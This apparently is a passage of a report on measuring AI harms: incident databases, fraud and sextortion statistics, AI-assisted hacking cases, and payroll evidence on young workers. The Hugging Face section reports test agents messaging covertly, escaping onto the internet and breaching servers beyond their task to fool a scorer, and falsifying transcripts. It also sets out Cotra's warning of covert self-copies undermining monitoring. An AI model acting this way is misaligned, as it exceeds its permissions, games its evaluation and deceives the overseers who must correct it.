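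MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort these incidents by cause and severity. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the version of 10 June 2026. Malicious actors account for 567 of its 1,498 incidents, or 38%. Failures and limitations of AI systems come next with 314, and socioeconomic and environmental harms are last with 24, or under 2%.

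Most of the malicious incidents involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Classification Overview* put 329 of 426 (77%) in that category. In that version, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those reported in 2025. If the tracker's classification has not changed since, about half of the incidents added after that version were malicious, so the rise may have levelled off. The MIT AI Risk Repository warns that reporting is voluntary and that such patterns are only indicative.

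*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 entries that the database's editors added from May to July 2026 into ten groups. The largest is scams and impersonation, with 27 entries. The smallest is economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms, with 5, and some of those have little to do with lost work, such as claims that software helped petrol stations coordinate higher prices and that a hiring tool secretly scored applicants.

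The number of entries does not show that scams do five times as much harm as economic change. Atherton says that the groups do not measure how often each harm happens. Many of the entries about political deepfakes, for example, come from Kosovo because he chose to search the local press there and work backwards. The entries also cover harms of very different sizes. One is about a man in India who lost about $2,000, and another is about a pensioner in Ontario who lost nearly $1 million. A company that replaced 5,000 clerks with software would also get one entry.

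A larger database isn't necessarily more useful. The OECD's AI incident monitor holds more than six times as many incidents because software collects them from the news automatically. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, but only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

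The contents of an incident database can also become news. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline saying that a study had found such fraud "on an industrial scale". The study was the blog post, which drew on a database made up mostly of news articles.

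### How an event gets into a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an event must pass through to be counted in an incident database. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, make a record that survives, and disclose it to a person who reports it. The database's editors or software must then capture the report, and the event must fall within the database's scope.

A father who hears what sounds like his daughter's voice on the telephone might send $10,000 to a supposed kidnapper. He would discover the fraud within hours, when his daughter answered her phone. He would probably attribute it to AI, since he recognised her voice and she never made the call. His bank would have a record of the payment, and the police might take a statement. Disclosure is the stage most likely to fail, because he may be too embarrassed to tell a reporter. If he does tell one, the story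 is dramatic enough for a newspaper, a contributor may well submit it to an incident database, and it clearly falls within the database's scope. The batch from summer 2026 includes several very similar cases.

If an accounting firm uses software for work it would otherwise have hired a graduate to do, the graduate never sees an advertisement and doesn't know she has missed a job. If she wonders why so few firms are hiring, she can't tell whether the cause is AI, high interest rates or a cautious manager. The firm keeps no record of people it didn't hire, and the partners have little reason to disclose their decision. A journalist might write about the poor market for graduates, but that gives contributors to an incident database no particular event to submit. Even if someone reported her case, the editors look for discrete incidents and would probably not count a job that was never created.

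Losses at each stage compound. If the scam has a 50% chance of passing each of the six stages and the graduate's case has a 10% chance, their chances of ending up in the database are 1 in 64 and 1 in a million. With these invented figures, one entry of each kind would represent 64 scams and a million people who were never hired. The true ratio is unknown, but it could easily be large enough that the harm with 5 entries is more common than the one with 27.

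The same stages help explain the trend. Deepfake fraud is recent, uses famous people's faces and is easy for a newspaper to illustrate, so its share of database entries could grow faster than its share of the harm.

### Dividing incidents by use

Some of these biases matter less if analysts compare two years in the same database, because a bias that stays constant cancels out. But analysts still have to account for growth in the use of AI. If twice as many people use a chatbot and twice as many come to harm, the chatbot is no more dangerous per user than before. Mengesha and colleagues therefore divide their estimate of harm by an estimate of use.

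This works best for self-driving cars, because American regulators require companies to report certain crashes. Relevant crashes rose 90%, from 537 reported in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell by roughly 40%. The crash reports also show how much news-based databases miss. Abraham and colleagues found only 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database for July 2014 to February 2025.

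The estimates for chatbots and self-harm are less certain. They are based on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and they extend that rate to all the main chatbots.

| American chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All such conversations | 4 million | 12 million | ×3 |
| Those in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | ×1.7 |
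| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | ×0.55 |

By this estimate, chatbots became much safer per conversation, but the number of bad responses rose by 1.6 million. The share of conversations with bad responses is more useful for judging whether developers' safeguards work, while the total is more useful for comparing AI harms by size. However, a bad response only creates a risk of injury, and most of these conversations probably did not end in one.

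Dividing by use doesn't work for fraud, because the relevant figure is the number of attempts, which criminals don't disclose. Mengesha and colleagues tried the calculation for deepfake investment scams in the United States. The AI Incident Database had 13 matching entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025, but some entries covered whole networks of scams, so the estimated number of victims in 2025 ranged from 23 to 970,166. They thought it more likely than not that attempts were growing faster than losses, which would mean that people were getting better at avoiding the scams. But they classified the trend as unknown, which was right given such a wide range.

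Abraham and colleagues also try to correct for media attention and for delays in reporting, which averaged 170 days for self-driving incidents, but they still consider statistical models inadequate on their own. They recommend that a panel of experts use the corrected data to judge which of six phases a harm has reached, from "no evidenced occurrence" to "rare and mitigated". Health authorities worked this way during the Covid pandemic, when case counts were also incomplete. Such a panel could say that deepfake fraud is spreading rapidly without putting a number on it, but it could not say whether the fraud costs more than lost jobs do.

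### Whether severity ratings help

A $2,000 scam and a $1 million scam each count as one entry, a problem that severity ratings may not solve. The MIT tracker uses a language model to rate every incident for ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and environmental. Giudici and colleagues measure how concentrated these ratings are with versions of the Gini index, which is normally used for income inequality. They find that the ratings are most concentrated for environmental harm and least concentrated for malicious content, and suggest that the most concentrated kinds of harm may deserve closer attention.

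That suggestion is hard to accept, because the index rises when incidents bunch together at one level of severity, even the lowest. If every incident had the same rating for environmental harm, one version of the index would be 0.462, and the actual score is 0.461. On Giudici and colleagues' separate measure of how severe the direct harms are, environmental harm comes last and malicious content first. So environmental harm ranks first for concentration because almost no incident in the database did serious environmental damage. Giudici and colleagues do warn that a high index score doesn't show that a harm is severe or common.

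Concentration is more informative when measured by losses per victim. Of the 201,266 people aged 60 and over who complained to the FBI in 2025, 12,444 lost more than $100,000 each. This 6% must have lost at least $1.24 billion in total, or 16% of the age group's total losses, and the true share is probably much higher. This is further evidence that cybercrime losses have a heavy tail, and the average loss of $38,500 describes few of these victims well.

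### Sexual images made without consent

Financial loss is a poor measure of some of the worst things people do with AI. In 2025 the FBI received 214 complaints that mentioned AI and concerned the sexual abuse or exploitation of children. Losses totalled $9,866, or about $46 per complaint. The average loss in an AI-labelled investment fraud was $145,000, so a ranking based only on financial losses would give one such fraud more weight than 3,000 of these complaints.

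Sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual pictures of a victim, has the same problem on a larger scale. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about it in 2025, an unknown number of which involved AI. People under 20 made 11,316 of them and lost $1.3 million, an average of $115 per submission. The FBI says that shame and fear often stop victims from asking for help, which probably keeps many of them from reaching the third or fourth stage of reporting.

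Incident counts aren't a much better measure of harm. Atherton lists 12 entries for sexual images in the summer batch, including cases in Tasmania, Texas and Illinois where pupils had apparently made fake nude pictures of classmates. One entry covers a New Jersey man whom prosecutors accuse of publishing hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography. That entry counts the same as one for a single picture on Snapchat, however many women appear in the albums.

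AI is probably responsible for a larger share of the harm from fake nude images than of the harm from fraud. Scammers stole billions by telephone and email before chatbots existed. People also faked photographs before AI, but few schoolchildren had the skill to make a convincing nude picture of a classmate. Now they need only an app and an ordinary photo. Most of the harm in such cases would not have happened without AI.

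Mengesha and colleagues conclude that sexual deepfakes are now common enough for population surveys to detect, and that such surveys and data from online platforms would be better evidence than incident reports. In a country with 10 million teenagers, a survey that found 1% of them had been victims would imply 100,000 cases. Researchers could also ask how long the pictures stayed online and whether the victim changed schools or needed medical help, to compare the harm, at least roughly, with that of losing money or a job.

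## Case reports of AI-assisted crime and of AI agents acting without permission

Incident counts rarely show how much of a crime depended on AI. A detailed case report can, if somebody saw both what the AI did and what happened to the victims. An AI company can read a customer's requests to its model but usually can't see inside the victims' networks. The police and the victims see the damage but may have to guess how the attacker caused it.

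### An extortion campaign in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its programming tool Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the campaign affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

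In the method Anthropic (2025) calls "vibe hacking", a coding agent (an AI model that writes and runs programs by itself) carried out operations on the victims' networks. This goes further than the help people had in the RAND trial.

Even if all 17 organisations had paid the highest ransom, the total would have been $8.5 million, about 0.04% of the cybercrime losses that Americans reported to the FBI for 2025. The theft of medical records also harms people in non-financial ways.

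The evidence comes from Anthropic, which can more reliably know what its own model did than who was using it, because several people can share an account. If Anthropic is right to refer to "a cybercriminal", one person did what might otherwise have taken a team. It's still unclear how many organisations that person would have attacked without AI.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) also mentions a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. The RAND trial did not cover sales of this kind.

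In November 2025, Anthropic reported another campaign in which attackers used AI in a similar way, and attributed it to a state-sponsored group engaged in espionage. Such a group can pay trained hackers and wait months for a result, so it might well have succeeded without AI. The case is evidence of what AI can do in an attack, but only weak evidence about whether a lone criminal could use AI to carry out a similar one.

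### A hacker and six accomplices in South Korea

Police have confirmed a similar case in South Korea, although no court has yet tested their account. Korea JoongAng Daily reports in *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* that a self-taught hacker and six accomplices broke into about 90 organisations between September 2025 and October 2026. They allegedly stole 8.2 million records from hospitals, universities, golf courses and other victims, and demanded a total of 360 million won ($272,000) from 38 of them.

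何 (2026) reports in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* that the alleged ringleader started using a coding agent and an automated system for testing network security at the end of August 2026, and broke into 60 companies in the next 44 days. That leaves about 30 break-ins for the previous twelve months. By this rough comparison, his rate rose about sixteenfold, from about 2.5 break-ins a month to about 41.

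Some of the increase probably had other causes. 세계일보's *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* reports that he also began attacking a wider range of companies indiscriminately, so the later targets may have been easier. But even if easier targets and practice account for a fourfold increase, AI would still have quadrupled his output. None of the controlled trials found an effect that large for hacking.

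From 2019 to 2022 the man carried out simulated attacks for a security company, and The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that he learned to hack there. Because he had not studied computing, 세계일보's headline says that "anyone can hack" has become reality, but he was much closer to a professional than to the novices in the RAND trial. The case therefore suggests that AI can greatly increase what a skilled attacker does, which a trial of novices could not show.

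Seoul police say that an attack on this scale used to require a whole hacking group. AI seems to have replaced the additional hackers, but this attack still involved seven people, because somebody had to get the victims to pay. One accomplice recruited callers on Telegram, promising that each call would take only 30 seconds, and the callers telephoned and texted employees of the hacked organisations.

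Only one company paid the group, according to the broadcaster SBS, cited in Cybernews' *South Korea hackers net $226 from extortion attempt*. It paid 300,000 won ($226), less than a thousandth of what the group demanded. The group may have made more, since police are still checking whether other victims paid without reporting it, and only 15 organisations had reported any damage when police announced the arrests.

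Police say they recovered all the stolen personal records, some of which concerned children at private academies, but they are still investigating whether any of the data leaked. The companies also have to pay to repair their systems, which the ransom figure doesn't include. Even so, break-ins increased sixteenfold while the income from them rose far less, so the number of successful attacks can be a poor measure of harm.

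### More than 100 break-ins for $5,000

NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* carries an October 2026 Reuters report on a hacker who seems to have done almost none of the work himself. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, had found about two dozen cases in which criminals left an AI tool exposed on the internet, which let him watch how they used it.

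The most active of them wrote instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters and had his agents try to break into more than 1,200 websites. They succeeded at over 100, usually after about 23 hours. Fagerland estimates that the AI cost roughly $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in.

If a human hacker needed the same 23 hours and charged $50 an hour, each success would cost $1,150. Websites worth between $50 and $1,150 to a criminal would then be profitable to attack with an agent but not with a human hacker. AI could therefore make many small organisations worth attacking for criminals who used to ignore them.

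The evidence for the break-ins is better than in the Anthropic case, because Reuters identified the victims from the hacker's records and contacted them. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents had taken. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the affected site contained only product support information. Many of the hundred successful break-ins may therefore have done little harm.

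Fagerland concludes that AI agents can now carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention. Google's threat researchers had said in September that they had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on real targets. IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* describes one of their cases, in which agents collected thousands of logins in under six hours, but a person had written the prompt and the instructions. By that standard, Fagerland's hacker wasn't running a fully autonomous attack either. Fagerland and Google mostly disagree about what counts as autonomous. In both cases, one person could attack far more than was possible by hand.

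Safeguards stopped some of this activity. The security company Acronis found an operator who had used 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Cybernews' *AI attack mesh lets one hacker run global campaign* reports that commercial models helped him build his system but repeatedly refused to look for weaknesses or exploit them, and that this pushed him towards weaker models that he ran himself. The hacker Fagerland watched, by contrast, appeared to be using Claude Code with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

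Acronis, like the companies behind the fraud projections, sells protection against the threats it describes. The cases may also overrepresent careless attackers, because both Acronis and Fagerland found theirs through a server or tool that the attacker had left exposed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Each agent had to retrieve hidden data by exploiting a particular flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to work alone, without internet access.

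Some of the tasks were impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved correctly, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the attack. Agents stuck on them kept trying, found a way to exchange messages through a shared service, and eventually got onto the internet.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigated what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

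The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. Most of those that joined the attack were looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents joined in even after noting that attacking an outside company was beyond the scope of their task.

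OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

The attack fits neither of the two harms Gates named in January, because the agents weren't helping a criminal and didn't take anybody's job. The Reuters report mentions other such incidents in 2026, in which agents from major AI companies, acting without permission, broke into government websites and tried to manipulate people.

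The attack is unusually well documented. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, and the outside investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. However, OpenAI chose the period the investigators could study and had the right to remove confidential information. The investigators relied heavily on AI to analyse the transcripts, and they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the damage. The evidence for what the agents did from 7 to 13 July is therefore much stronger than the evidence for OpenAI's claims about how well it can prevent another such attack.

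### What near misses can show about catastrophe

The yearly rate of catastrophes from incidents like this one is the number of incidents per year multiplied by the share that become catastrophic. Suppose there are four incidents a year. The rate is then 0.4% a year if one in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe, and 0.004% if one in 100,000 does. Better records of near misses can make the incident count more accurate, but people who disagree about catastrophe mostly disagree about the share of incidents that become catastrophic.

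Although the attack was a near miss, it showed that agents running in separate test environments can organise a joint attack, and that their developer can fail to notice one within hours. Before July, someone could reasonably have assumed otherwise on both points.

A case report can also show what kept the damage small. In this case, the agents wanted to pass a test and had no use for wider destruction. In a summary of the investigation for Redwood Research, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The choice of target also limited the harm, since a similar break-in at a hospital could have endangered patients. But the agents chose the target because they expected to find information about their test there, which gives little assurance that the next incident will do as little damage.

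METR wants investigators of such incidents to establish whether the agents would have been willing to do something more severe in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Researchers could test this in a simulation where the obstacle is a hospital's network. If the agents stopped there, that would be some evidence that few near misses become catastrophes. If they continued, luck would be a more likely explanation for the low damage in July.

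### Nearly four years without a catastrophe

The absence of a catastrophe is also evidence, but it is weak. If catastrophes happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). This falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3, so *T* years without a catastrophe rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*T* a year.

No AI-caused event has killed a million people, the Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly four years ago. With *T* = 4, the upper limit is 3/4, or 0.75 a year, so the record alone cannot rule out an average of one such catastrophe every 16 months.

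| True yearly rate | Chance of no catastrophe in four years |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 82% |
| 0.01 | 96% |
| 0.001 | 99.6% |

The figure of 0.75 is the highest rate the record leaves open, not an estimate of the true rate. Four years without a catastrophe are far more likely if the true rate is 0.001 than if it is 0.75. But they are almost as likely at 0.01 as at 0.001, so the record is little help in distinguishing these two lower rates, as with the fifty quiet years in the earlier invented example. Lowering the upper limit to 0.01 a year would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

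The lack of a catastrophe so far is a poor reason not to worry about one. The record is also compatible with a catastrophe every 16 months, but that is an equally poor reason to expect one. Narrowing the range of plausible rates requires other evidence, such as forecasts, experiments or near misses.

The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant, which is doubtful when AI is changing so quickly. A chatbot from 2022 could not have carried out the attack on Hugging Face. If only the past year is relevant to today's systems, *T* is 1 and the upper limit rises to 3 a year, which is higher than almost anyone's estimate.

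### Precursors or contained failures

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, sees the July attack as a precursor of something much worse. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity, she says the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, measured from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, when single agents altered tests or looked up answers.

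She expects that by early 2027 the most advanced agents will probably be able to run copies of themselves covertly inside an AI company. Those copies could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models as the company hands more work to AI. She also fears that this was the last clear warning. The agents had already learned to falsify parts of their transcripts to fool the scorer, and did so in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined. Agents that used the same methods against human investigators might be much harder to catch.

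Cotra's evidence for the change in behaviour is strong. Her claim of "halfway to takeover" is much harder to assess, because nobody knows how long the remaining half is or whether progress will be steady. A reader who replied to her essay suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do it. This explains the July attack well, but it is only partly reassuring, because agents that pursue an assigned task by any available means can also do great damage.

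The cases of 2026 can also be read as failures that people found and contained. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The model responsible for most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity. OpenAI had stopped all use of the model by 25 July. In South Korea, police used AI to help with their investigation and arrested all seven suspects within about four months of opening it.

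This reading gives OpenAI too much credit for containing the attack, though it is right about the outcome. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Agents had started leaving one another messages on 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the hacking test, but they decided it could continue. After an outage in early July they repaired the affected system and resumed testing, and within a day agents were back on the internet.

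The alert that finally led OpenAI to the cause came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Many of the agents had stopped running on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine. OpenAI did contain a later incident, in which agents had gained control of part of its research network.

Containment may also be harder next time. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon, and warns in its technical report that attackers may start using groups of cooperating agents. In July OpenAI could shut down the main model because it held the only copies. If criminals ran a similar group of agents on a model that anyone can download, no company could shut the model down, and defenders would have to stop each attack separately.

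## Labour-market data

Payroll records and household surveys can show losses that incident databases miss, such as jobs that accounting firms no longer offer to graduates. In the United States, employment has fallen among people in their early twenties in the occupations most exposed to AI. There is no clear sign yet that AI has raised overall unemployment, and economists disagree about how much of the fall in young workers' employment it caused.

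### Young workers in American payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for firms with more than 26 million American workers in total. The paper follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, and the researchers sorted their occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

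Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22 to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three groups grew by about 10%. For every 1,000 young people in the exposed occupations at the start, there were about 890 at the end. If their numbers had grown like their peers', there would have been about 1,100, so the shortfall was about 19%. With data up to July 2025, the same calculation gave 15%.

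About half of the shortfall, 110 of the 210 jobs, is an actual fall in employment. The rest is growth that other occupations had and these did not. The comparison may also count some people twice. If a young man can't find work as a programmer and becomes a care assistant, he lowers the number in one group and raises it in the other. Employment across the whole age group fell by only 1.9%, although it rose by 11% among people aged 35 to 40.

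Older workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap. Employment grew by about 6% across the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses, and cite a similar finding from a 2025 analysis by Yale's Budget Lab.

Employers reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer of them. The rate at which young people left their jobs fell after 2022, by at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Pay grew at much the same rate in more and less exposed occupations, though the records cover only basic salary, not bonuses or shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

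The 19% figure compares occupations across all the firms in the sample, so trouble at particular employers could explain part of it. If banks employ many young people in exposed occupations and have a bad year, those occupations will shrink even if AI plays no role. The researchers therefore also compare occupations within each firm. Their regression includes a separate effect for each firm in each month, which removes anything that affects all the firm's staff equally. If a bank cuts its young analysts by 20% and its young security guards by 5%, only the difference counts towards the estimated effect of exposure.

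These within-firm estimates also suggest a decline among the most exposed young workers, but their precision varies with the choice of firms. They changed more than the simple comparison did when the researchers improved their data. Earlier versions of the study gave a within-firm decline as the main result, and one put it at 16%. The August 2026 version leads with the simple comparison because it requires no modelling choices. This makes the result easier to understand, but the simple comparison rules out fewer causes other than AI.

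The 19% figure can't be applied to the whole country because ADP's customers are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the ADP sample grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the difference was only 2.2 points and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap in professional, information and financial services is similar in both sources, at over 20 points. The sources differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows much faster growth in the most exposed occupations. A change in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses may explain some of this difference.

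### What counts as exposure

Payroll records don't show whether AI has taken over any of a worker's tasks, so researchers give each occupation an exposure score. Most of the results above use one that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. It starts from an American database of the tasks in each occupation. A task counts as 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and as 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model. If four of an occupation's ten tasks count as 1, four as 0.5 and two as 0, the occupation scores (4 + 2) ÷ 10, or 0.6.

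A score of this kind describes what AI could do. It doesn't show whether anyone in the occupation uses AI, or whether halving the time a task takes means the employer needs fewer people. A second measure, the Anthropic Economic Index, counts the tasks people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do. It also separates requests in which a person hands over a whole task from those in which the person works on it with Claude's help.

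Employment of 22 to 25-year-olds has fallen in the occupations where people most often hand whole tasks to Claude, but has grown about as fast as anywhere in those where people most often work alongside it. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues put both measures and overall use into one regression, only handing over tasks predicted a significant fall for the youngest workers, and the predicted fall was smaller for older workers. They regard this as their most direct evidence about how AI might be affecting jobs, though they stress that none of their results measures what AI has caused. Higher interest rates are another possible explanation, but they would not obviously hit young people in these occupations in particular.

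However, the usage data cover only one company's users and rely on Claude to classify the requests. The main result depends less on which general exposure score is used. With five other scores, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10% to 13%.

A third measure is whether workers or employers say they use AI. The best study of this kind, from Denmark, found no effect on employment.

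### Slower hiring and graduate unemployment

Slower hiring can raise unemployment even if layoffs don't increase. Suppose that each month 1% of workers lose their jobs and 25% of the unemployed find one. Unemployment then settles at about 3.8%. If only 20% of the unemployed find a job each month, it settles at about 4.8%.

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others, especially among young workers. People in these occupations aren't losing their jobs at a faster pace, but they take longer to find new ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) reaches a similar result with different measures of exposure and adoption. It also finds that highly exposed workers have become less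 likely to switch jobs, and that what they do within their jobs has changed more than it has for other workers.

If AI is closing off first jobs, recent graduates should be affected early. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for this effect in the monthly household survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate. They studied 22- to 25-year-olds who had a bachelor's degree and had left education, and compared June to August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years. Comparing the same months matters because graduates' unemployment is normally almost two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

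Fairlie and Wu found no jump in young graduates' unemployment in 2026, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. They also calculated a broader rate that includes people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. It was nearly two percentage points higher than the official rate, but it didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

That result is reassuring about the summer of 2026, but it conflicts less with the payroll records than it seems to. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop is employed, so she doesn't raise the unemployment rate, although the payroll study would show one fewer analyst. And if AI had already made it harder for graduates to find work in the comparison years, 2024 and 2025, an equally bad summer in 2026 would not stand out.

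The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* gives a different argument against AI as the main cause. Unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people both with and without degrees, although those without are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This suggests that something broader has weakened the market for young workers. AI may still be one of several causes. In the ADP records, the most exposed occupations also did worse when the comparison was limited to jobs that few graduates do.

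The newest employment totals, from November 2026, cover white-collar work as a whole. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the American economy has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US estimate it would have if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

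The fall of 700,000 is better evidence than the gap of 1.5 million, which depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause of the first losses. In September 2023, five months after the fall began, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*.

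### Interest rates and the pandemic

Interest rates started to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and many technology companies were ending a hiring boom around the same time. To test such explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and allowed for other differences between occupations. The table gives the results for 22- to 25-year-olds in firms with records going back to 2018.

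| Differences between occupations that the estimate allows for | Change in employment relative to the least exposed fifth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Share of job adverts that offer remote work | −15.2 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote job adverts and degrees together | −8.0 |

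Allowing for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction work, tend to have little exposure to AI. The test is imperfect because its measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that make goods, and the rises of 2022 may have affected office work more. But the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall, which is hard to explain by interest rates alone.

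A correction of pandemic over-hiring can explain the first part of the decline in young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, but probably not the rest. By mid-2020, their employment had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations, compared with 2018 and 2019. It was roughly back to its old level by November 2022. A correction should have ended there, but relative employment then fell another 17 points. The result barely changes when computer occupations are excluded, and shrinks only slightly when technology firms are excluded.

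An older trend may still be contributing. Employ America notes that recent graduates had higher unemployment than other workers before the pandemic, and that the difference has widened since early 2021. In a February 2026 follow-up report, the payroll researchers allowed that AI may not have had a meaningful effect until 2024, according to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026). If so, something else caused any part of the gap that opened in 2023.

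Education makes the largest difference in the table. Controlling for the share of workers with degrees halves the estimate, and adding interest rates and remote work makes it statistically insignificant. One interpretation is that the pandemic damaged young people's education and made graduates less attractive to employers. Another is that AI particularly harms graduates because it is good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, in which case controlling for degrees removes some of AI's own effect. The payroll data are consistent with both interpretations, so the true figure for these firms could plausibly be anywhere between about 8 and 18 points, even before considering unmeasured causes.

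### Remote work

Remote work is the most serious alternative explanation to AI, because both affect largely the same jobs. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.77 between occupations' exposure to AI and their suitability for remote work. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

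Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work makes beginners a worse investment. A junior employee takes up some of a senior colleague's time, which the firm recovers later if the junior learns quickly and becomes senior. When people work from home, supervision takes longer and learning is slower, so firms prefer to hire someone with experience, even if AI does none of the junior's work.

The researchers tested the idea with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million online job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they analysed the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They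 estimate that, relative to construction carpenters, about one in 20 new hires of financial analysts has shifted from a junior to a senior worker.

A regression can attribute too much of an effect to one of two such similar measures, especially if one is more accurate than the other. Lambert and Schindler checked for this with simulations and concluded that the AI measure would have to be implausibly inaccurate for such an error to explain their result. They also found that firms and regions that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than others with a similar mix of occupations.

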